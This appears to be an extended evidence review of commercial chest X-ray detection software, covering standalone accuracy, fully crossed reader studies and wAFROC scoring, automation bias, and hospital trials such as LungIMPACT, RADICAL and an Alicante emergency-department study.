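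The reference standard probably explains part of the difference. Radiologists write routine reports to answer a doctor's question, so one checking the position of a pacemaker may not mention an old, harmless nodule. If ChestView correctly marked that nodule, the mark would count as a false positive. "Mediastinal mass" is also narrower than Gleamer's category, which includes any enlargement of the mediastinum or hila. 63 of the patients were lying down, a position in which fluid spreads out behind the lung and is harder to see. But when Bosbach and colleagues counted only standing patients, sensitivity for effusion rose to just 0.77.

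The radiologists could open the AI results while they wrote their reports, and any who relied on the software's boxes would have brought their reports closer to its results. This should have favoured the software, so agreement with reports written without AI might have been even lower.

None of this applies directly to Chest XRay. Bosbach and colleagues describe the ChestView they tested as a convolutional network built with Detectron2, a standard toolkit for detecting objects in images. This is a conventional design rather than a foundation model. The Bern results are better evidence of how far a product's accuracy can fall between its maker's test and daily hospital use.

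The comparison with Rayvolve also shows how much the results depend on thresholds. Rayvolve found 94 of the 111 effusions and gave 23 false flags, while ChestView found 81 and gave 6. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.85 for both, so the choice between them depends on whether a hospital minds missed effusions or false flags more. In Ankara, Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues found a similar trade-off. At the default settings, vendor A's program was more sensitive for nodules, effusions and fractures, and vendor B's was more specific. Vendor B's program wasn't clearly better overall, although its network was trained on about 4 million radiographs and vendor A's on some 300,000.

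### Small findings and the radiologist's own misses

A single sensitivity for "pleural effusion" covers everything from a thin rim of fluid to fluid around most of the lung. In the Danish study, *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested the four programs on X-rays of consecutive adults from four hospitals. Two chest radiologists set the reference standard, with a third where they disagreed. They had access to each patient's earlier and later imaging, which makes small findings easier to confirm than on the X-ray alone.

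The programs found between 62% and 95% of all effusions, and between 63% and 90% of pneumothoraces. For small effusions and pneumothoraces the range was 9% to 94%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Raises Doubt About AI Sensitivity for Smaller and Multiple Findings*, and for vague airspace disease it was 33% to 61%. The images date from 2020 and the study from 2023, so current versions may well do better. But a single average can still hide poor results on small findings. If a test has 80 large effusions and 20 small ones, and the software finds 78 of the large and 6 of the small, its sensitivity is 84% even though it missed 14 of the 20 small effusions, which a tired doctor might also miss.

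Those cases matter most for software that assists a doctor. The Sheffield radiologists had reported 43 of the 72 visible cancers. A program that also found 43 would have a sensitivity of 59.7% whether it found the same 43, which would add nothing, or a different set that included all 29 the radiologists had missed. Researchers can distinguish these outcomes by comparing the results patient by patient, but a standalone test cannot show whether a radiologist who had missed a cancer would change the report after seeing a box there, when most of the day's other boxes had been false.

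## Reader studies: whether clinicians find more with the software

DeepHealth doesn't seem to have published a reader study of Chest XRay, and neither Imaging Technology News nor Hall mentions one in reporting the clearance. The published reader-study results are for earlier products, mainly Gleamer's ChestView US 1.0 and Qure.ai's qXR-Detect.

### Reading every case twice

In a reader study, doctors read stored radiographs with and without the software, and researchers compare their answers with the reference standard. Gleamer and Qure.ai both used a fully crossed design, in which every doctor reads every case both ways. This design keeps the software from seeming to help just because better doctors used it or because it was used on easier cases.

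Doctors who read the same cases twice, once with the software and once without, may remember in the second session what the software marked in the first. Gleamer therefore left at least a month between sessions, and Qure.ai left at least 28 days. If everyone read without the software first, they would also be more practised by the second session, and the gains from practice would be attributed to the software. To avoid this, Qure.ai divided its cases into blocks. Readers had the software's help with alternate blocks in the first session and with the remaining blocks in the second.

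Some researchers leave no gap between readings without and with the software. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026), six intensive-care doctors recorded a diagnosis for each radiograph, immediately looked at the software's heatmap of the same image, and then recorded a final diagnosis. This method shows exactly which diagnoses changed, but some of the corrections might have come from looking at the image a second time. Jinkyeong Sung and colleagues in Seoul, whose crossover study Health Imaging covered in *Detection system helps radiologists quickly, more accurately spot major findings*, warned that reading with and without the software in quick succession introduces bias.

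Any result from a reader study is uncertain for two reasons. Other radiographs might contain nodules that are harder to see, and other doctors might trust the boxes more or less. For a score averaged over *R* readers and *C* cases, the variance of the gain is roughly

*a*²/*R* + *b*²/*C* + *e*²/(*R* × *C*)

Here *a* is the standard deviation of the gain between doctors, *b* is the standard deviation between cases, and *e* covers the remaining chance variation, such as one doctor's lapse of attention on one image. Suppose *a* is 0.04. With four doctors, the first term alone gives a 95% interval of about 0.04 each way, however many cases they read. With 16 doctors, that falls to about 0.02 each way. A company that counts only the uncertainty from the cases will report too narrow an interval.

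### ChestView US with two kinds of doctor

For its FDA submission, Gleamer had radiologists and emergency physicians read 240 cases, with a panel of US board-certified radiologists setting the reference standard. The readers judged whether each case had a finding and gave a score for how confident they were, and Gleamer used those scores to calculate AUCs with and without the software. The summary released by the FDA gives these gains in AUC, with 95% intervals:

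| Finding | Radiologists | Emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 0.038 (0.026–0.052) | 0.136 (0.107–0.170) |
| Mediastinum/hila abnormality | 0.057 (0.039–0.077) | 0.158 (0.140–0.178) |
| Consolidation | 0.059 (0.038–0.079) | 0.099 (0.083–0.116) |
| Pleural space abnormality | 0.034 (0.019–0.049) | 0.127 (0.078–0.180) |

Both groups improved in every category, and the emergency physicians improved more, as one would expect if they missed more to begin with. Their improvement is useful because at night an emergency physician may treat a patient before a radiologist has read the image.

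Suppose that 60 of the 240 cases had a nodule and 180 did not. Pairing each case that had a nodule with each that did not makes 10,800 pairs. The nodule gain of 0.038 means that the average radiologist ranked about 410 more of those pairs correctly with the software, or about 4 in 100. The average emergency physician ranked about 1,470 more correctly, or about 14 in 100.

The importance of a gain of 4 in 100 depends on how well the radiologists did without the software. If they already ranked 90 pairs in 100 correctly, the software removed more than a third of their errors, but if they ranked 75 correctly, it removed about 15%. Gleamer plotted the readers' curves in the summary, but the text gives only the gains.

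A higher AUC doesn't always mean that doctors found more nodules. A radiologist might report a nodule with a confidence of 60, then raise that confidence to 90 after seeing a box around the nodule. That can improve the AUC even though the patient gets the same report. Gleamer measured sensitivity, which would show how many extra patients the readers flagged, but the text of the public summary doesn't include the results. Gleamer also left out the number of readers, how long they took, the number of cases with each finding, and whether half of the readings with the software came before those without it.

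The number of readers matters because Gleamer's intervals are surprisingly narrow. Its interval for radiologists and nodules extends about 0.013 each way, compared with 0.029 for the main result of Qure.ai's study, which had 18 readers and 301 cases. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different measures. Gleamer may have had many readers who responded in much the same way, or its calculation may have covered only one of the two sources of uncertainty.

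### A score that depends on location

Ordinary AUC is an odd measure for software that draws boxes, because a reader can flag the right patient for the wrong reason and still get full credit. Qure.ai's main measure was wAFROC, short for weighted alternative free-response receiver operating characteristic. Readers mark each suspicious place and give it a score. In the standard version of the method, researchers then pair each patient who has an abnormality with each patient who has none, and calculate for each pair

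∑ₗ *w*ₗ *ψ*(*x*ₗ, *y*)

Here *x*ₗ is the reader's score for abnormality *l* in the first patient, and *y* is the highest score the reader gave to any false mark in the second patient. The score for an abnormality counts only if the mark is in the right place. The function *ψ* is 1 if *x*ₗ is higher than *y*, ½ if they are equal and 0 if it is lower. An abnormality or an image without a mark gets the lowest possible score. The weights *w*ₗ add up to 1 for each patient, so a patient with five nodules doesn't count five times as much as a patient with one. The wAFROC is the average over all pairs of patients.

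Suppose a patient has a nodule in each lung. A radiologist marks the left nodule with a score of 80, misses the right one, and marks a harmless crossing of two ribs with a score of 90. In a healthy patient, the same radiologist makes one false mark with a score of 40. Ordinary AUC compares each patient's highest score, 90 and 40, and counts the pair of patients as fully correct. Under wAFROC, the left nodule adds half a point and the right one adds nothing, so the pair scores 0.5. If the radiologist had marked only the crossing ribs in the first patient, AUC would still count the pair as fully correct, but wAFROC would score it 0.

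A reader who scattered marks at random over every image would have an AUC of about 0.5 but a wAFROC near 0, so the same score means different things on the two scales.

Qure.ai's 18 readers were radiologists, emergency physicians and family doctors. Their overall wAFROC rose from 0.6894 to 0.7505, a gain of 0.0611 with an interval of 0.0320 to 0.0901, according to the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics. All but one of the readers improved. The gains differed a good deal between categories:

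| Category | wAFROC without software | wAFROC with software | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.727 | 0.791 | 0.064 |
| Pleura | 0.783 | 0.846 | 0.063 |
| Mediastinum, hila and heart | 0.686 | 0.777 | 0.092 |
| Bone | 0.712 | 0.813 | 0.102 |
| Hardware | 0.723 | 0.733 | 0.010 |
| Other | 0.798 | 0.833 | 0.035 |

The small gain for hardware, such as pacemakers and tubes, makes sense because the software located hardware less well than anything else when Qure.ai tested the software without clinicians.

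The readers' ordinary AUC rose much less, from 0.847 to 0.872. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from pointing readers to the right place in patients they already thought were abnormal. That can matter if, for example, a doctor has noticed an effusion but overlooked a broken rib. The pattern did not appear in *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities* (2022), in which 12 physicians read 230 radiographs with and without another commercial program. Their AUC and a similar location-sensitive score both rose by 0.025 with the program.

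Qure.ai also published the figures that Gleamer left out. With the software, readers' sensitivity rose from 89.0% to 93.4% and their specificity from 55.6% to 62.2%. False marks fell from 0.42 to 0.33 per image, so the readers didn't find more simply by marking more. The low specificity probably reflects the task, since a mark in any of six categories could make a clean image count as a false alarm. The confidence interval for specificity is also very wide, from 43% to 68% without the software, which suggests that few of the images were completely clean.

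Qure.ai didn't publish separate results for its three kinds of doctor, so its study can't confirm that non-specialists gain more. It is also hard to say which company's software helps more, because the studies used different measures and different cases.

### An older ChestView, and who gains most

The best-known study of Gleamer's software in a medical journal is *Using AI to improve radiologist performance in detecting abnormalities on chest radiographs* (Bennani, Regnard and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2023). It tested version 1.2.0 of the European ChestView, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It included 500 patients from Cochin Hospital in Paris who had a chest CT within 72 hours of the X-ray, and a senior chest radiologist used the CT to help set the reference standard. The images dated from January 2010 to December 2020, according to AuntMinnie's *AI improves x-ray reads for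 rads with varying experience*.

Twelve radiologists each read half of the images with ChestView and half without, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study*. The table shows how much their sensitivity rose, in percentage points.

| Finding | Chest radiologists | General radiologists | Residents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 5.7 | 38.6 | 34.3 | 26.2 |
| Consolidation | 10.3 | 10.9 | 21.1 | 14.1 |
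| Pleural effusion | 8.1 | 12.6 | 5.0 | 8.5 |

Sensitivity for nodules rose by 12 points on average, according to *Opinion paper*, a 2025 article that argues for using ChestView. Specificity also rose by about 3 to 4 points for effusion, consolidation and masses in the mediastinum or hila, and stayed the same for pneumothorax. The average sensitivity gains can mislead, because a hospital whose chest radiologists read every X-ray should expect a gain closer to 6 points for pneumothorax than 26. With four readers in each group, some of the differences are probably due to chance, such as the residents' small gain for effusion.

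The average reading time fell from 81 to 56 seconds. It fell by 38% on normal images and 17% on abnormal ones, which is encouraging because most radiographs in ordinary practice are normal. *Evaluation of the Performance of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Algorithm*, a 2024 study of AZmed's Rayvolve, reports a similar reduction of 35.8%, but that was only 8.2 seconds per examination. Those readers must have started at about 23 seconds, so the readers in the two studies were probably doing quite different tasks. In the Rayvolve study, the readers' AUC rose from 0.759 to 0.88.

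More recent work mostly supports the idea that less experienced readers gain more. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025), 18 readers, ranging from board-certified radiologists to junior radiographers, read 125 images twice, a month apart. All six groups improved with the software, with the junior groups improving most, and most of the differences between groups shrank. The readers seem to have read the images without the software first, so practice may explain a little of the gain.

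Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues (2024) tested Imagen's Chest-CAD, the predicate for qXR-Detect, in *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*. Some of them worked for Imagen. AuntMinnie's *AI lifts nonradiologists' x-ray interpretation skill levels* reports that the software helped physicians who weren't radiologists interpret X-rays better.

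The extra gain for non-specialists can be small, though. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) covers products approved in Japan, including one for nodules that nine radiologists and nine non-specialists tested on 320 cases. The radiologists' AUC rose by 0.051 and the non-specialists' by 0.069. The two groups had started only 0.017 apart, so there was little difference for the software to remove. In Gleamer's FDA study, the emergency physicians gained nearly 0.1 more than the radiologists for nodules, so the radiologists may have started much further ahead.

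The software doesn't seem to teach inexperienced readers much. Chassagnon, Billet and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from the machine*, followed eight radiology residents through 500 chest radiographs and concluded that AI assistance was not an effective learning tool. A hospital that relies on the software to bring junior doctors up to a specialist's level would probably lose that benefit whenever the software is unavailable.

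### Correct marks that doctors reject

Software can improve a doctor's report only if the doctor accepts its correct marks, and doctors reject many of them. AuntMinnie's *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study* describes an experiment in which an algorithm alone found 82.5% of lung nodules, while radiologists found 56.7% without it and 62.9% with it. Accepting every mark would have helped them find far more nodules, but they would have accepted the false marks too. With the algorithm, the radiologists' detection of pneumothorax rose from 79.2% to 96.5%, close to the algorithm's 100%.

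The difference between the two findings is plausible. Once a box marks a pneumothorax, a radiologist can often confirm it by following the edge of the collapsed lung. But a faint spot inside a box may still look like a vessel or crossing ribs, and the radiologist can't check without another examination.

The qXR-Detect results suggest the same thing. The software alone had an overall wAFROC of 0.839, well above the 0.7505 for readers using it. Qure.ai may have used different cases for the two tests, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

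Researchers can't estimate the software's benefit by adding its findings to the doctor's. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the program hChestXR with one emergency physician. The program contributed most for pneumothorax, nodules and rib fractures, while the physician more often found collapsed areas of lung and fluid in the lungs that the program missed. The paper also gives combined results, but notes that they don't represent a doctor working with AI, because the physician would have to accept every correct mark and ignore every false one to get the full benefit.

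### Wrong marks and missing marks

Doctors can also trust the software too much, which researchers call automation bias. Real software makes too few errors in a small set of cases to measure this well, so researchers often add errors deliberately. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs four times, once without help and three times with invented AI results. Those results included eight false alarms and four misses, but the invented AI still had an AUC of 0.87, high enough to pass for a real product.

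According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the clearest estimate of the effect comes from mammography. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale of suspicion. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

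Those numbers probably overstate the danger from a box on a chest X-ray. The radiologists had to choose a category, and the AI suggested one, whereas a box only marks a place and the doctor still has to decide what is there. The comparison is also between right and wrong suggestions, so part of the drop may come from losing useful advice rather than from being harmed by bad advice.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), an experiment with marks on brain scans, is closer to Chest XRay in this respect. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Without AI, inexperienced readers gave scans the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings. When the AI put a false mark on the scans, that number fell to 7. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had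 only three readers, so the figures are imprecise, but they suggest that the doctors who gain most from correct marks are also the most easily misled by false ones.

A missing mark can also do harm. In *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* (2021), a physician correctly identified a cancer but withdrew the finding after the software failed to mark it. This single case doesn't show how often that happens. With ChestView US, a doctor in that position would see a line of text stating that the software had found no region to mark, which the doctor could easily take as a second opinion.

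The results of a reader study with real software already include nodules that doctors dismiss because the software didn't box them. Suppose 30 patients each have a nodule, and a doctor working alone finds 18. The software's correct boxes help the doctor find four more, but the doctor dismisses one of the original 18 because it has no box. The study will record a net gain of three, but a gain in AUC won't show that one patient was worse off with the software.

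The balance of benefit and harm can be worse for beginners. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants interpreted radiographs before and after they saw a heatmap and a yes-or-no answer from an AI. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would improve overall accuracy if it were right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, the threshold would be about 42%. Commercial software easily exceeds both thresholds. The students' overall accuracy rose, but their accuracy on examinations that showed disease fell by 3.4 points, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at the overall figure.

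### The objection that too many patients are sick

Reader studies use far more abnormal cases than doctors normally see. Half of the patients in Bennani's study had a visible abnormality, and in a Seoul study of AI and lung nodules, described by RSNA, 60 of 120 radiographs came from people with lung cancer. By contrast, 72 of the 5,235 radiographs in the Sheffield comparison of commercial products showed a cancer. Bennani's readers, in Paris, had no time limit and no information about the patient's history or symptoms. Critics can reasonably argue that such conditions exaggerate the software's benefit.

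The main reply is that in a crossed study, the same doctor reads the same patients with and without the software, so an unusually large share of sick patients affects both readings and can't by itself produce a gain. Sensitivity and AUC also don't depend directly on how common a disease is. This reply is convincing, though limited, and the improvement is too consistent across products and countries to be an artefact of the case mix.

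But doctors may behave differently when disease is rare. At the published accuracy of ChestView US, about 82% of nodule flags would be right if 20% of patients had a nodule, but 37% would be right if 3% did. After weeks of mostly false flags, a doctor may start to skip them, which would reduce the benefit of the software. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) suggests that radiologists may also unconsciously shift their own threshold for calling an image suspicious when a reading list contains more cancers than usual. A crossed design can't detect either effect, because the doctors see the same unusual mix of cases in both sessions.

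The same gain in sensitivity benefits fewer patients when the finding is rarer. Bennani and colleagues found a rise of 12 percentage points for nodules. With that rise, clinicians would detect nodules in 24 more patients per 1,000 if a fifth of the patients had one, but in only three or four more if 3% did.

The missing patient history probably exaggerates the benefit as well. A radiologist who knows that a tall young man has sudden chest pain will search the edges of the lungs for a pneumothorax anyway, which leaves less for the software to add. The lack of time pressure has the opposite effect, since a rushed doctor misses more and might gain more from the software's boxes. These experiments don't show which effect is larger, so their gains can't reliably predict how many extra findings doctors at a particular hospital will make.

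Most reader studies also end when the doctor answers, although the patient's care depends on what the doctor does next. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) used an online simulation to test whether an AI alert changed the diagnoses of emergency physicians in Turkey and their decisions to order a chest CT. They concluded that the AI redirected CT use but did not reduce it, so a hospital that bought such software to save on scans might not do so, even if its doctors found more collapsed lungs.

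## Trials and observation in hospitals

Only studies in working hospitals can show what doctors do after they see a box and what happens to the patient. The best of these are randomized trials, which assign the software to patients, days or hospitals at random. None of the trials below tested Chest XRay or ChestView. US hospitals have had little time to study Chest XRay, which the FDA cleared only in September 2026. DeepHealth claims 2.8 million examinations a year at European hospitals, but it is unclear whether any of these hospitals has measured the software's effect on patients.

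### Two Korean trials of detection software

The clearest positive result comes from a trial of people without symptoms. In *AI Improves Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs in a Health Screening Population*, Nam, Hwang and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people at health checkups to have their X-rays read with or without detection software, apparently Lunit's. The main outcome was how often the reader detected an actionable nodule, one that needs further tests.

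Readers detected actionable nodules in 31 of 5,238 people (0.59%) with the software and 13 of 5,238 (0.25%) without it, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-based CAD algorithm shows value in 'real-world' setting*. That is about one extra detection for every 290 people, with a 95% interval, calculated from those counts, of one in 170 to one in 1,000. Readers also detected eight malignant nodules with the software and none without it. If each of the eight were equally likely to occur in either group, the chance of all eight being in the software group would be 1 in 256, so the other group probably had some cancers that readers missed.

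The trial does not show that anyone lived longer. RSNA reported that the researchers were planning a similar CT study that would look at clinical outcomes. PLCO, an earlier large US screening trial, offered people yearly chest X-rays without AI and found no reduction in lung cancer deaths. ChestView US is indicated for patients with symptoms or a suspected problem, so its users would mostly see a different kind of patient.

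A newer trial at health checkups used low-dose CT instead of X-rays. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026) reports that radiologists found nodules in 52.9% of people when they used AI and 32.6% when they did not. They also recommended more follow-up scans when using AI. No one in either group was diagnosed with lung cancer during the reported follow-up.

The other Korean trial took place in an emergency department, a setting closer to the intended use of ChestView US. *Conventional Versus Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Interpretation of Chest Radiographs* (Hwang, Goo and colleagues, 2023) compared readings with and without detection software for patients with acute respiratory symptoms. The trial again randomized which patients' X-rays the doctors read with the software. The software made no significant difference to accuracy, and the doctors recognized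 about two-thirds of the patients with acute chest disease in both groups.

This result is disappointing after the large gains in reader studies. One likely reason is that the doctors, unlike many readers in experiments, knew why the patients had come in. Acute disease also tends to be larger and easier to see than an early nodule, so the software has less to add.

The trial might have had a different result with less specialized doctors. Another trial, *LuAna*, will test whether AI helps general practitioners read chest X-rays more accurately. Its protocol, *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, appeared in July 2026. *LuAna* has no results yet, and its main outcome is accuracy rather than patients' health.

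### LungIMPACT: faster reports but no faster diagnosis

LungIMPACT, a trial in five English hospital trusts, tested a different use of the software, moving suspicious X-rays up the reading list. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, ran version 4.0 of Qure.ai's qXR on the X-rays of adults referred by their family doctors. At each site, they randomized the weekdays on which the software flagged possibly abnormal X-rays in the reading list. The doctors and radiographers writing the reports could see the software's marks on all days.

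The trial ran from July 2023 to December 2024, with follow-up to June 2025. It covered 93,326 X-rays and 558 patients with lung cancer. The ratios below compare geometric means, which very long waits distort less than ordinary averages, so they don't exactly match the medians.

| Time from X-ray to | Median without alerts | Median with alerts | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
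| CT, all scans | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| CT, scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91–1.10) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

The alerts clearly made reports faster, but they had no measurable effect on anything that followed. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis didn't differ significantly either. The result for diagnosis is still compatible with a change of about a week in either direction. The result for early CT scans is tighter and leaves room for a change of less than a day. (The median for all scans is so long because many patients had a CT weeks later for an unrelated reason.)

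The result is unsurprising in hindsight. The alerts saved 13 hours at the median, but diagnosis took about 46 days, or 1,100 hours. Even if all the time saved had carried through to diagnosis, patients would have waited only about 1% less. Most of the delay came later. In April 2025 the median wait for a chest CT was 15 days, and only 477 of the trial's patients, split almost equally between the two groups, had one within the recommended 72 hours.

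*Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes radioX, an earlier trial of a bigger change by some of the same researchers. Radiographers reported the X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious images for a CT the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, without any AI. The trial had only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the contrast with the later trial suggests that an early report helps mainly if a scanner is free.

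LungIMPACT's interim results, presented in late 2024 and covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *Chest x-ray AI triage can improve lung cancer CT routing*, reported a shorter time to CT. The final analysis did not find this effect, so any hospital that had bought the software because of the presentation would have relied on a result that was not confirmed.

The trial provides little evidence about the value of the marks themselves, because both groups had them. Woznitza and colleagues argue that a comparison with no AI at all would probably not have shown a meaningful difference in time to CT either. This doesn't really follow, because marks could lead a doctor to report a tumour that would otherwise have gone unseen for months, and this could have happened equally in both groups. The result also doesn't show whether alerts help with a collapsed lung, where an hour may matter much more than it does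 for cancer.

### RADICAL in Glasgow

RADICAL, the Scottish counterpart, also tested qXR for prioritizing suspected lung cancer. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which all sites start without the software and switch to it one after another. Nine hospitals in three sectors of Glasgow's health board switched at two-month intervals. A computer chose the order at random, according to Veeva's registry entry for the study, *Radiograph accelerated detection and identification of cancer in the lung*.

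The design lets researchers compare a sector with its own past and with sectors that have not switched yet. It needs careful analysis because more of the later X-rays come from sites with the software. If CT waits were falling across Glasgow anyway, the software would appear to have shortened them in a simple comparison. The three sectors can switch in only six possible orders, so randomization offers much less protection here than in LungIMPACT, which randomizes hundreds of days.

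The study covered 87,000 X-rays, with 12 months of data collection and 12 months of follow-up, according to the University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study*. The university says the project proved that hospitals can integrate the software, but does not say whether the software affected waiting times or patients. Four of the project's six papers were still being written, so the main result seems to be unpublished.

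*Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (Steel, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 radiologists, radiographers and administrators before the software arrived, and with 14 of them again at least five months afterwards. Most thought that patients with suspected cancer now reached CT faster. They may be right, but staff in LungIMPACT could have had the same impression from the faster reports.

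Before RADICAL, according to the interviews, the family doctor usually told the patient about a suspicious X-ray and requested the CT. With the software, hospital staff could phone the patient directly. If waits turn out to be shorter, these calls may be part of the reason, and a hospital could introduce them without buying any AI.

### How other changes can look like an effect of the software

This problem is worse in before-and-after studies, which compare a hospital with its own past, without randomization. In NHS Grampian, in northern Scotland, the mean time to treatment was 58 days before the hospital introduced AI and 51 after. But only 68 patients had lung cancer, and Woznitza and colleagues point out that the service also gained a radiologist, administrative support and a "pathway navigator". SHTG (2024), Scotland's health technology assessment group, judged the evidence on time to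 treatment inconclusive. The new arrangement cost an extra £3.59 per X-ray.

Another English trust cut the time between X-ray and CT from 6 days to 3.6 after introducing AI. It extensively redesigned its services at the same time, which the researchers called a significant limitation.

Differences between the kinds of patients in each group can mislead in a similar way. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI shines in ‘real-world’ setting* describes a US comparison of 12,728 X-rays from portable scanners with GE HealthCare's AI and 14,669 from scanners without it. The hospital used both types in intensive care, but used only the scanners without AI in the emergency department and on other wards.

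Suppose radiologists take an average of one hour to report an intensive-care X-ray and three hours to report one from a ward, whichever scanner took it. If all the AI scanners' images come from intensive care but only half of the other scanners' images do, the average waits will be one hour and two hours. The software will seem to have halved the wait even though it had no effect. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the intensive-care images, though the sickest of those patients may still get one type of scanner more often.

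The benefit also depends on how busy the department is, because moving an X-ray up the list saves no time when no other scans are waiting. A study of more than 11,000 CT scans at the University of Chicago found that triage software shortened report times during working hours but made little difference at quieter times, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage software significantly reduces radiology report turnaround times, with a caveat*. A hospital that tested such software only on weekdays could easily overestimate its benefit at night.

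A Spanish regional hospital addressed the common worry that more marks will mean more CT scans. It compared August to December 2024 with the same months of 2025, after it had installed AI in the emergency department. Using the same months helps, because chest infections are seasonal. AuntMinnieEurope's *SERAM 2026* (2026) gives these results without naming the product:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
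| Chest X-rays | 5,075 | 5,198 |
| Referrals to lung specialists | 280 (5.5%) | 218 (4.2%) |
| Chest CT scans | 282 (5.6%) | 280 (5.4%) |

The CT rate barely changed, though the figures are compatible with an increase of about 0.7 percentage points, or some 36 extra scans. The fall in referrals is too large to be chance alone, but a new referral rule or a milder autumn could have caused it. It is also unclear whether the fall was good for patients, because the hospital may have spared people unnecessary appointments or some may have missed appointments they needed. Only records of their later diagnoses could settle this.

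### The extra work, and the cancers doctors reported as normal

LungIMPACT provides the best figures on disagreements between software and doctors. The two differed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays (30%). Experienced radiologists and reporting radiographers then reviewed 26,505 of these X-rays.

The reviewers found nothing that needed action in 21,511 of the 26,505 X-rays they reviewed. The other 4,994 (19%) needed action, and 3,077 of those had incidental findings for the family doctor to deal with. The paper's abstract gives a higher total of 6,750 actionable cases, which seems to include the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

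False nodule marks were common. The reviewers agreed with 1,306 of the software's nodule marks and rejected 5,783, so only 18% of the marks they reviewed were correct. This figure understates the software's accuracy, because the reviewers saw only X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed about something. Staff said they could dismiss most false marks quickly.

Three Glasgow radiologists who regularly reported chest X-rays told Steel and colleagues that the software slowed them down. One thought it might mean reading 1,400 X-rays a week instead of 1,500. Another lost time arranging the AI image on the screen beside the current and earlier X-rays, and was frustrated that the software couldn't use the earlier ones. ChestView US also returns its boxes on a separate copy of the image, so it could cause similar delays. These could offset some of the time readers saved with ChestView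 in Bennani's study.

The possible benefit is clearest among the 558 patients with cancer. Woznitza and colleagues grouped them by whether the software and the radiology report had noted any abnormality:

| Software | Report | Patients with cancer | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 days |
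| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

For 53 patients, almost one in ten, the software marked something, but the person writing the report, who could see the marks, reported the X-ray as normal. These patients waited about ten weeks longer for a diagnosis than those with abnormal findings from both the software and the report. Readers have also rejected correct marks in reader studies.

But doctors could not necessarily have spared all 53 patients the ten-week delay. A mark for an enlarged heart was also enough to put a patient in this group, and the tumours that doctors overlook are often small ones that might have needed a CT to confirm. The researchers knew of only a few definite errors by the person reporting, and they plan to examine the cases in detail.

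### ChestView in a Spanish emergency department

The study closest to routine emergency use of ChestView comes from Alicante. Silva Afonso, Gallardo-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of an artificial intelligence-assisted system*, ran the European version on 346 randomly selected chest X-rays from 2024. The hospital's radiologists report emergency X-rays only on request, and the emergency doctor's own reading usually guides treatment.

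The full paper by Silva Afonso and colleagues compares the software with the reports that doctors had written at the time and with a new reading by an expert radiologist:

| Finding | Patients with it | Found by ChestView | In the emergency report | Found by expert radiologist | ChestView's false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule or mass | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 22 |
| Consolidation | 52 | 21 | 11 | 31 | 14 |
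| Pleural effusion | 58 | 31 | 27 | 50 | 5 |
| Pneumothorax | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Mediastinal or hilar mass | 29 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 16 |

ChestView did best on nodules, where it matched the expert and found six more than the emergency reports listed. This is encouraging but far from certain, because there were only 10 patients. It missed more than half of the consolidations and nearly half of the effusions, both worse results than in Bern. The comparison slightly favors the expert because the reference standard was based partly on the expert's own reading.

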